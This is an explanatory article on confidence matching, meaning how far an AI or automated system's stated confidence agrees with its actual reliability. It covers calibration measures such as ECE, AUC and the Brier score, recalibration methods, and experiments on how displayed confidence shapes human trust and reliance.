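# Confidence matching: aligning or separating what an autonomous system says about its certainty and how reliable it is

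## What confidence matching is and where the idea came from

Confidence matching means making the confidence an autonomous system expresses agree with how often the system is right. Designers do this to help people judge when to rely on the system. Researchers also deliberately mismatch the two to learn how much of people's trust comes from the system's performance and how much comes from the confidence it expresses.

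An image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories, might print "95% sure" beneath every label but get only two labels in three right over a long run. A user who believes the display would expect one mistake in twenty labels, when the actual rate is one in three. If the program printed "67% sure" instead, it would make the same mistakes, but the user would know to look for them.

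### The basic terms

*Reliability* is how often the system is right or performs its task successfully. *Stated confidence* is what the system tells the user about its chance of being right, whether through a number, a word, a colour, an icon or a robot's gesture. The two can differ, since a designer can change the display without changing the program behind it. The system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its reliability, and underconfident when it is lower.

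Stated confidence can match reliability on average but not in each case. If a classifier labels ten of fifteen items correctly and reports 67% confidence in every label, its average confidence matches its accuracy. The user learns that about five labels are wrong, but not which ones. To help the user find them, the classifier has to report higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. How well its confidence separates the two is called its *discrimination*. A system can discriminate well and still be badly overconfident. For example, a system that reports 99% confidence on its right answers and 90% on its wrong ones ranks them correctly but greatly overstates its chances of being right on the wrong ones.

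The remaining terms describe the user. The 2004 review *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, found that researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or a kind of behaviour. Lee and See defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the system or leaving it in control. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. *Self-confidence*, the user's own estimate of being right without the system, also affects whether they rely on it. An experiment that measures only trust or only reliance can therefore miss changes in the other.

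*Trust calibration* is the fit between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust tends to produce *misuse*, which here means relying on the system when it is wrong, and distrust tends to produce *disuse*, which means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley used both words a little more broadly in 1997, for overreliance on automation and neglect of it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

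The word "calibration" thus has two meanings in this field, which are easy to confuse. A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, and a person's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Confidence matching rests on the hope that calibrated confidence will lead to calibrated trust, but that depends on human psychology, and a user may ignore a well-calibrated display.

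Lee and See add two measures of good trust that are relevant to confidence displays. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; with poor resolution, a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the user's trust. *Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's capability. A single statement of average reliability, given at the start, can do little to improve temporal specificity, but showing confidence for each decision at least gives the user something to follow.

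### Two reliabilities, two levels of confidence

The simplest experiment on confidence matching crosses high or low reliability with high or low stated confidence, which gives two matched systems and two mismatched ones. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Shows "95% sure" | Shows "65% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right 14 times in 15 (93%)** | Matched, high: trust should be high, and the system deserves it | Underconfident: trust should fall short, leading to disuse |
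| **Right 10 times in 15 (67%)** | Overconfident: trust should run too high, leading to misuse, until the errors show | Matched, low: trust should be modest, and the user should check the work |

Suppose a user is right 80% of the time alone, knows it, and on each case goes with whichever source seems more reliable. With the matched systems, the user chooses well, following the one that is right 93% of the time and overruling the one that is right 67% of the time. The user also follows the overconfident system, so their accuracy drops from 80% to 67%. The user overrules the underconfident system and stays at 80%, when following it would have raised their accuracy to 93%. Both mistakes lose 13 points, but only the overconfident system leaves the user worse off than working alone.

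The matched, low system, which has low reliability and reports low confidence, is the easiest to misread. Its display works as intended when it lowers trust. Confidence matching is not a method for making people trust machines more, and a designer who wants only acceptance has a reason to prefer the overconfident version.

The predictions for the mismatched systems also depend on time. A new user has only the system's claims to go on, and Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) write in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that people with no record to judge by commonly assume machines are perfect. Users should therefore trust an overconfident system highly at first, which can lead to misuse. Once its errors become visible, trust may fall lower than it would for a more modest system with the same errors, because the user has seen it be wrong while claiming to be sure.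 The system can then fall into disuse, which Parasuraman and Riley attribute largely to false alarms, each of which is a small overconfident statement.

When a system is underconfident, the surprise is pleasant. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, describe such cases as expectancy violation, in which people react to the gap between what they expected and what they got. A result better than expected can produce a good reaction. On that view, underconfidence might do little lasting harm to trust. It could still waste much of the user's effort in the meantime.

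### Why researchers cross the two

Many experiments vary only the automation's reliability. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), for example, people completed 40 trials with automation at different levels of reliability. Higher reliability predicted higher trust after the last trial. A participant's general propensity to trust also predicted higher trust, and reliability did not predict that propensity. Results like this show that people respond to performance, but not how they would have responded if the machine had also told them how sure it was.

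The opposite design holds reliability fixed and varies stated confidence. Since performance is the same for everyone, any difference in trust must come from the stated confidence. But changing the stated confidence also changes how well it matches performance. If a reliable system is changed from showing high confidence to showing low confidence and trust drops, the experimenter cannot tell whether people prefer confident systems or dislike mismatched ones.

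Crossing the two separates these explanations. Write T for average trust, with the first letter for reliability and the second for stated confidence, so that T(LH) is trust in the unreliable system that shows high confidence. The quantity of interest is how much more a confident display helps a reliable system than an unreliable one:

[T(HH) − T(HL)] − [T(LH) − T(LL)]

The difference is zero for people who attend only to performance, because both brackets are zero, and for people who attend only to claims, because the brackets are equal. It is also zero for people who weigh both but never compare them, adding some trust for good performance and some for a confident claim. On an invented seven-point scale, such people might give T(HH) = 6, T(HL) = 5, T(LH) = 4 and T(LL) = 3. People who compare the claim with the performance might instead give 6, 5, 2 and 4. For them, a confident display raises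 trust in the reliable system by one point and lowers trust in the unreliable one by two, so the difference is 3.

The same expression can be rearranged as [T(HH) + T(LL)] − [T(HL) + T(LH)], which is trust in the two matched systems minus trust in the two mismatched ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, and in this design it is the effect of matching. It combines the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence, which may well differ in size or even direction, so the averages for the four systems matter more than the single number. Trust ratings also cluster near the top of a scale, which can create or hide an interaction. Finally, participants must be able to compare the system's stated confidence with its reliability for the design to detect an effect of matching. They can do this when the mistakes are obvious, such as a squirrel labelled "cat", but a patient given a wrong diagnosis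 may never find out.

Other experiments cross reliability with something close to stated confidence and are easy to confuse with this design. Two of them, in which the system never states its own chance of being right, are filed under "Reliability calibration" in the TAS UseCase Library. According to its *About Us* page, a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems set up this online catalogue so that researchers could reuse tried scenarios. Lu, in *Classifier + EEG*, describes a flight-monitoring task by Choo and Nam in which participants watched four dials run by software of high or low reliability, after hearing that either experts or novices had written it. This varies the system's reputation, which is a claim someone else makes about it. Lu, in *Crime-mapping collaboration*, describes an experiment by Bobko and colleagues that crossed reliability with transparency,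 meaning how much the software agent reveals about its working. One of their hypotheses was that reliability and transparency would interact, with transparency making no difference to trust in a reliable agent but improving the calibration of trust in an unreliable one.

### From autopilots to language models

Concern about misplaced trust is older than the idea of displaying confidence. In *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ingram (2023) dates interest in how people and machines work together to the 1960s and says that early experiments came largely from the armed forces and aviation, where autonomous equipment was easiest to find. Many participants were therefore highly trained people from a distinctive culture, so the early findings may not apply to the general public.

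*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) starts its history in the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread and studies found users following advice that was plainly wrong. In 1987, Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines changes, aiming to calibrate users' trust in such aids. In 1994, Lee and Moray connected trust and self-confidence to people's use of automation, and described calibration as the correspondence between trust and capability. The same year, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that encodes specialists' rules. The information improved their sense of how reliable the system was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, an early sign that trust and reliance can differ. Parasuraman and Riley's paper followed in 1997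 and Lee and See's review in 2004.

By then the practical question was what a machine should display so that people's trust follows its capability. McGuirl and Sarter's answer, in a 2006 paper on decision aids, was "dynamic system confidence information", a display of confidence that changes with the situation. In a 2008 study that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues told some participants how reliable a combat identification aid was. Those who weren't told trusted and relied on the aid less. Later work turned to cars and robots. Helldin and colleagues wrote about presenting "system uncertainty" to drivers in a 2013 paper, which *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) cites along with McGuirl and Sarter's. Also in 2013, in *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues took as their ideal a user whose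 trust rises and falls with the robot's performance.

Machine learning changed the problem, because a classifier typically produces a confidence value along with each label. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez write in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that researchers have often argued this value should be a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the label is correct. Conventional models often fail to meet that standard. Harris and colleagues give one reason, which is that a model trained on cats and dogs, and built on the assumption that its training categories cover everything, will label a squirrel as one or the other with high confidence. Ordinary software can therefore produce a mismatch between confidence and reliability without anyone intending it. With language models, the problem now extends to prose, because the length and wording of an answer can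 suggest certainty without a number, as in the experiments of Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025).

### Other names, and another meaning

"Confidence matching" is not a standard term, and a search for it will miss most of the research. Studies of how systems display their confidence use "system confidence information", "system uncertainty" or simply "AI confidence". Displayed confidence that agrees with performance is usually called "calibrated", but the word for the opposite varies. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) uses "miscalibrated" in its title and "uncalibrated" in its abstract. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues contrast "well-calibrated" with "miscalibrated" confidence scores, while Harris and colleagues refer to calibrated and uncalibrated classification models and call a conflict between confidence and performance a "mismatch".

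The user's side also goes by several names. Lucas and colleagues treat "warranted" and "appropriate" trust as close relatives of calibrated trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues report that the field has no single definition of appropriate trust. They also quote an early definition of trust calibration as the relation between reliance and reliability. That definition uses reliance, a behaviour, where Lee and See use trust, an attitude. Two papers can therefore both report better trust calibration even if one measured questionnaire answers and the other counted how often people followed advice.

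In the psychology of groups, the phrase has an established but different meaning. Confidence matching is when people making a decision together adjust the confidence they express to match their partner's, as in a 2017 study by Bang and colleagues. This doesn't require accuracy, so two people can match each other perfectly while both are far too sure.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect between people and machines in *As Confidence Aligns*. Drawing on research on human pairs, they ran a randomised experiment in which people made decisions with an AI that displayed its confidence. The participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's. If a person's accuracy stays the same, any such shift changes how well their self-confidence matches it, for better or worse. The user in the earlier example was right 80% of the time and knew it, but a display of "95% sure"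 or "65% sure" may change both the user's view of the system and the self-estimate they compare it with.

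## How a match or mismatch is built and measured

Before an experimenter can match a system's confidence to its reliability, or break the match on purpose, they have to choose a way to measure the gap. The simplest measure uses only averages. Suppose a system handles n cases and shows confidence c on each, and let y be 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

average gap = (sum of c)/n − (sum of y)/n

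which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, defined their conditions this way, with average confidence below, at or above an accuracy that never changed.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore define perfect calibration separately for every level of confidence p:

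P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

Of all the answers shown with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. No finite record has enough answers at each exact level to check this. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, a measure they take from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues:

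ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 when average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. It has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on how the cases are binned. If a single bin holds every case, ECE reduces to the absolute difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

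Neither formula measures discrimination. A common measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, uninformative confidence scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the system tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

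### Four systems that are right equally often

Four hypothetical systems give identical answers to 100 cases and get 70 right. They are right on 54 of the 60 easier cases and 16 of the 40 harder ones. The systems differ only in the confidence they show.

| System | Shown on the 60 cases (90% right) | Shown on the 40 cases (40% right) | Average gap | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
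| **B** | 90% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| **C** | 99% | 70% | +17.4 points | 0.174 | 0.79 |
| **D** | 40% | 90% | −10 points | 0.50 | 0.21 |

System C's mean confidence is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70% = 87.4%, which is 17.4 points above its accuracy. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.174, the same size as the gap because C is overconfident in both groups. System D's confidence is 50 points too low in one group and 50 points too high in the other. These errors partly cancel in its mean confidence of 60%, so the average gap makes D look mildly underconfident and closer to a match than C. ECE detects both errors because it averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction.

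System A matches perfectly by both measures, but its confidence can't help a user choose when to rely on it, as with the earlier classifier that reported 67% for every label. It does let the user predict correctly, without checking any answers, that about 30 in 100 will be wrong. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* treats such forecasts of average performance as the real benefit of calibration. It traces the example of the calibrated but useless forecaster to papers from around the 1980s, and argues that later work, including Guo and colleagues' paper, made this less clear by presenting calibration as a way to catch individual errors.

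A mismatch does harm when it changes whether the user follows the system, so the harm depends on the user. Suppose someone takes the display at face value, is equally accurate on both groups of cases, and follows the system whenever its stated confidence exceeds their own accuracy. If they are right 80% of the time alone, they ignore A and stay at 80%. With B they follow the 60 confident answers and do the other 40 cases themselves, which gives 54 + 32 = 86 right. They do the same with C, since 99% is above 80% and 70% is below it, so C's overconfidence does them no harm. A weaker user, who is right 60% of the time alone, gets 78 right with B but only 70 with C, because C's stated 70% on the hard cases exceeds their own accuracy and they follow it. With D, the stronger user gets only 64 right and the weaker one 52.

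The faults of A and C also call for different remedies. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads the user to misinterpret a confidence score, while a score with zero discrimination contains no information. A user who learned C's record could mentally lower its scores and do as well as with B, but no such adjustment would help A's user. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, was much like C on the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and Peters use as their example, with an AUC of 0.778 and confidence well above its accuracy.

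Some studies combine the two qualities in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. A scores 0.21, B 0.15, C about 0.19 and D 0.40, so the overconfident C scores better than the perfectly matched A. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses Murphy's 1973 method of splitting this score into "reliability", "resolution" and a part that depends only on how common each outcome is. Here "reliability" means a squared calibration error, not how often the system is right, and "resolution" means the discrimination of the forecasts, not the resolution of trust that Lee and See describe.

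### Ways of setting the match

Experimenters have the most control when they script the system's answers, because they can decide in advance which are wrong and how much confidence to attach to each. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed people a one-second animation of coloured dots and an AI's answer about which colour was most common, then asked whether the AI was right. The dot counts were identical, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. That confidence came from one distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. The distributions centred on about 73% and 27% in the standard condition, 88% and 50% in the overconfident condition, and 50% and 12% in the underconfident condition. A reversed condition swapped the standard pair, much like System D. The separation between the distributions was the same in every condition, so the overconfident and underconfident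 conditions changed calibration but not discrimination.

Scripting makes the system less realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a formula for this kind of script, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In the dot experiment d was 4, which gives an AUC above 0.99. People might learn to correct a signal that clear and still fail with one like GPT-3.5's. Scripted errors can also fall on cases that look easy, where a real system would seldom go wrong.

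Using a real model's raw scores solves the realism problem, but the experimenter has to accept whatever mismatch the model has. Comparing two models doesn't help much, because they usually differ in accuracy as well as in confidence.

A better comparison takes one real model and recalibrates it afterwards, so that two groups see the same answers and the same errors with different confidence. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017. A network that sorts images computes a raw score for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T first:

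confidence = largest value in softmax(raw scores / T)

Dividing the classifier's scores by a T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 raises it. The engineer picks the T that fits best on examples kept out of training. Dividing by T never changes which score is largest, so the labels and the accuracy stay the same. For one 110-layer image classifier, scaling with T reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. The fit assumes that later cases resemble the examples used to choose T.

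Li and Steyvers (2025) note that recalibration can repair calibration, but that better discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Histogram binning, which replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, would turn system C into system B. Isotonic regression, another common method, can stretch or squeeze confidence but cannot reverse its order, so the best it can do with D is show 70% everywhere, which turns D into A. ECE falls from 0.50 to 0, but the user still cannot tell which answers to check.

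Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used isotonic regression to recalibrate a network that forecast rain in Australia. Expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, and accuracy barely changed. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and their ratings followed the raw and the recalibrated forecasts about equally closely. This is weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter, because the raw forecasts were off by only about nine percentage points on average and each person saw 20 of them.

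Showing random confidence controls for the effect of simply having a confidence display. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, had students identify ships through a simulated periscope with help from a talking program that was right half the time. For one group, the program's voice fell when the advice was right and rose, as if asking a question, on any part that was wrong. A second group heard random rises and falls, and a third heard a monotone. Participants with the meaningful voice were much better at telling good advice from bad, while the random voice did no better than the monotone, so the benefit came from the information rather than a livelier voice. The result is limited because only the group with the meaningful voice learned beforehand that the program expressed certainty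 and practised telling the inflections apart, and because the signal was never wrong, unlike real confidence scores.

Nizri and colleagues showed one group realistic-looking weather probabilities but drew the weather at random. Participants' decisions followed these forecasts less closely than they followed forecasts with similar probabilities and real outcomes, so people were responding to the forecasts' track record as well as to the stated probabilities.

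### Measuring the user's side

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. Li and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I trust the AI's predictions" from 1 to 7, with separate questions about the predictions, the confidence scores and the AI's overall capability. Asking separately is useful because a user can reasonably stop believing a system's confidence while still valuing its answers.

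A questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and asked, among other things, whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance. Rehman acknowledges that this measures perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration, and that measuring actual calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance.

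Behavioural studies often have the participant answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Li and colleagues count how often participants switched to the AI's answer (adoption), switched to a wrong answer from the AI (misuse), or failed to switch to a right one (disuse). They also measure team accuracy as the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the final one.

In the first of their two experiments, with a well-calibrated AI, adoption was 57%, misuse 28% and disuse 73%. If all three rates covered only the tasks where the person and the AI first disagreed, participants would have taken 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice, so overall adoption would have been between 27% and 28%, not 57%. The rates must therefore have different denominators. Disuse probably includes tasks where the participant had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Readers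 can't compare misuse or disuse rates across papers without checking what each rate divides by.

Misuse also rises and disuse falls when someone simply becomes readier to accept advice of any quality. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") separates that readiness from the ability to choose well:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0, whether they accept 10% of it or 90%. In the early trials of the dot experiment's standard condition, participants judged the AI to be right on 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the end of 50 trials, the figures were 90% and 18%. These averages give a d′ of about 0.6 in the early trials and 2.2 by the end. Li and Steyvers also computed an ECE for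 the users, which comes close to a direct measure of trust calibration. It compares the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence with how often people judged it to be right at that level.

Decision time is a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, more confident people made both their first and final decisions faster. A quick acceptance may therefore indicate trust, but it may also mean that the case was easy or the participant was bored.

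People's trust ratings often don't match their behaviour. Participants in Nizri and colleagues' experiments gave similar trust ratings to every display except the one with random outcomes, although their decisions followed some displays significantly more closely than others. One likely reason is that each person saw only one display and had nothing to compare it with. Carter and colleagues had the same problem with a different scale. Separate groups rated a robot face and a bare camera lens as equally human-like, but when 17 other people rated both, they scored the face much higher. Another reason is that people can respond differently to two numbers while trusting the source of both equally. For example, someone whose trust in a weather service never changes will still treat a 90% chance of rain differently from a 60% chance.

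The two kinds of measure agree better when the signal is informative. In Carter and colleagues' study, trust ratings and d′ correlated at 0.57 among participants who heard the meaningful voice and at zero among those who heard the random voice. Each group had about 30 people, so both figures are rough.

People's self-confidence can also change without a similar change in their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it. The explanation raised their mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look successful.

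### What else changes when the match changes

When accuracy is fixed, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy can change only if average stated confidence changes by the same amount. This is the reason for crossing reliability and stated confidence in a two-by-two grid.

The match at each confidence level can change while the average confidence stays the same. If B showed 80% and 55% instead of 90% and 40%, its average confidence would still be 70% and its AUC would not change, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.12. The change could also affect how often the display gives warnings. If it flashed one whenever confidence dropped below 50%, B would give 40 warnings in 100 cases and the altered version none. D would give 60, of which 54 would be false alarms. Any difference in trust might then come from the interruptions.

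Randomly shuffling B's confidence numbers across the 100 cases keeps the average, the two values and the number of warnings the same. ECE rises to about 0.24, but AUC drops to about 0.5, so the shuffle removes both the match and the information about which cases B is likely to get right.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* shows how hard it is to change calibration without also changing how extreme the displayed probabilities are, even with one real model. Three groups of 100 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, and practised with a network that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the network's raw probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the third saw labels without probabilities. Recalibration cut the squared calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005, but it also made the displayed probabilities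 far more extreme, with over 80% of them either at most 10% or at least 90%.

When the participants later worked alone, only those who had seen the raw probabilities had become better calibrated. According to the paper, the novices' own judgments had been too extreme, and seeing cautious numbers helped correct this. If so, the numbers helped because they were cautious rather than because they were mismatched with the system's reliability. An overconfident display might have made the novices' calibration worse.

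According to *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people infer how confident a system is from how fast it decides and from what they already believe about its accuracy. To make stated confidence the only signal, an experimenter has to keep the system's response time constant and tell every group the same thing about its accuracy.

Whether participants can notice a mismatch depends on the feedback they get. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right. They could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people doing the task unaided were right about 65% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers gave participants feedback after each of ten practice tasks, but also told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them its overall accuracy.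 The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of this extra information.

In the dot experiment, by contrast, feedback came after every trial and nobody explained the AI's calibration. Even in the reversed condition, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, although 44% of participants in that condition never did much better than chance.

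People also need time to detect a mismatch from feedback. Over ten tasks, an AI that claims 80% and achieves 70% makes, on average, only one more mistake than its stated confidence implies. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, and a participant in a short session sees far fewer than that from an AI.

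## Why stated confidence changes trust and reliance

The simplest account of how stated confidence affects reliance is the rule behind the earlier examples. The user follows the system on a case when

stated confidence > self-confidence

and otherwise answers alone.

The four hypothetical systems from the previous section, A to D, show how much this comparison matters. Suppose the user has a 65% chance of being right on each case and knows it.

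| System | Shown on the 60 easier cases (90% right) | Shown on the 40 harder cases (40% right) | User follows on | Team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 70% | 70% | All 100 | 70 |
| **B** | 90% | 40% | The 60 easier | 54 + 26 = 80 |
| **C** | 99% | 70% | All 100 | 70 |
| **D** | 40% | 90% | The 40 harder | 39 + 16 = 55 |

The user would get 65 right alone, so only D makes the result worse. C is badly overconfident but still adds five right answers. It could have added fifteen, but the user also follows it on the harder cases, where it shows 70% confidence and is right 40% of the time. If C showed 60% on those cases, it would still overstate its reliability by 20 points, but the user would answer them alone and the team would get 80 right, as with B. C's overstatement on the easier cases does no harm, because the user would follow it at 90% as readily as at 99%.

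A mismatch therefore reduces accuracy only where the user's self-confidence lies between the system's stated confidence and its reliability. The loss is the number of cases times the difference between the system's reliability and the user's. For C, the loss is 40 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 10 right answers. With D, the user is on the wrong side of the threshold in both groups and gets 25 fewer right answers than with B. An experimenter could raise a system's stated confidence from 70% to 95% and see no change in reliance because the participants were already following it.

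The rule has a long history in research on automation. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, trace it to Lee and Moray's 1994 work, in which operators' use of automatic control rose and fell with the difference between their trust and their self-confidence. Lee and Moray's model was roughly

automatic control now = φ × (automatic control before) + w₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + w₂ × (individual bias) + noise

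where φ, w₁ and w₂ are weights. The first term represents habit and the third a person's standing preference for manual control. Either can hide the effect of a new display, at least for a while. Gao and Lee's 2006 model has a similar inertia, since a preference for automation builds up over successive decisions and changes behaviour only when it passes a threshold.

Williams and colleagues also cite results that contradict the rule. In one signal-detection task, participants relied on a system that they trusted less than themselves. Another study suggests that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation, even though the difference between the two may be small. In the model that Williams and colleagues trained on data from 340 people, the difference between trust and self-confidence also didn't explain every case. One likely reason is that following a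 system saves effort, which the rule doesn't account for. The rule is more useful for judging people's decisions than for describing how they make them.

The rule also assumes that users believe the display. To drop that assumption, let b(c) be the accuracy a user infers from a stated confidence of c, and let s be the user's self-confidence. The user then follows the system when b(c) > s. For a user who believes the display, b(c) = c, while for one who has learned C's record, b(99%) = 90% and b(70%) = 40%. Stated confidence can therefore affect reliance by changing either what the user infers about the system or the user's self-confidence, and experiments have found both effects.

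### Confidence as a cue to accuracy

People who know little about an adviser tend to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Price and Stone (2004) call this the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In each of their three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The two predicted the same number of stocks correctly, according to Stone's employer, Wake Forest University (2001), but the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the second and third experiments, confidence affected how knowledgeable an adviser seemed.

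In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct judgments the students thought the adviser had made. Users may therefore fail to discover a mismatch for themselves. To notice that a system is overconfident, they have to keep a fair count of its mistakes, and the students' counts seem to have depended partly on the adviser's confidence.

The heuristic may also discourage people from checking an adviser's accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that confident advisers influenced people regardless of accuracy when feedback on that accuracy was unavailable or cost money. People were also less interested in buying the feedback when the adviser was more confident. If users treat machines the same way, they would check an overconfident system less than one that expresses less confidence, even though the overconfident system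 needs more checking.

Hesitation can be more persuasive than confidence. Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues, in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, had 38 undergraduates read short puzzles to a humanoid robot over a video link. In one puzzle, James strengthens his heart if he does regular aerobic exercise, but he did not strengthen his heart, and the robot was asked what follows. The robot offered an explanation, such as a congenital heart defect. For half the participants, it raised its eyebrows and began with phrases like "That's easy". For the other half, it narrowed its eyes and began with phrases like "Hmm, that's a tough one". Participants accepted 75% of the uncertain robot's explanations and 63% of the confident robot's.

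In a second experiment, 45 people showed the same preference for uncertain explanations, but not for uncertain deductions, such as the conclusion that James did not exercise regularly. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that hesitation signals deeper thought and attention to alternatives, which matter more for an explanation than for a logical step.

The evidence is fairly weak. The first result relies on a one-tailed test with p = 0.04, although a regression that allowed for differences between people and problems gave the same p-value. About half the participants correctly believed that the robot's responses were recordings. The robot's remarks were also mostly about the difficulty of the problem, and a remark like "that's a tough one" doesn't necessarily express low confidence, because a person can find a problem hard and still be sure of the answer.

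In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain. Someone who knows that stock prices are hard to predict has good reason to doubt an adviser who is 95% sure of them. For such people, b(c) may rise with stated confidence up to a point and then fall. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a greater need for cognition (a taste for effortful thinking) were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, though enjoying thought may not be the same as being reflective about a forecast.

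### When a confident answer is wrong

Stated confidence has a different effect when people can see the outcomes. In their first experiment, Sah and colleagues varied an adviser's accuracy and confidence independently, much like the two-by-two design for machines. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants divided their probability among ten-pound ranges, received a fictional adviser's best range and confidence, and could then revise their estimate. The confident advisers were 95% sure on average and the unconfident ones 30% sure. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, for which the adviser was either always right or always wrong.

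Sah and colleagues found that accurate advisers gained from displaying confidence, while confident advisers who were wrong received low credibility ratings. They take this as support for the calibration hypothesis, which holds that people value confidence only when accuracy justifies it. Tenney and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with fictional eyewitnesses, whose errors hurt their credibility more if they had been confident. They proposed that people assume an informant is well calibrated until they get evidence otherwise.

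Sah and colleagues' experiment made that evidence easy to see. An adviser with a 95% chance of being right each time would make five errors in a row about three times in ten million, while one with a 30% chance would do so 17% of the time. Real systems are seldom so obviously overconfident. For example, when C shows 99% on the easier cases, it is still right nine times in ten.

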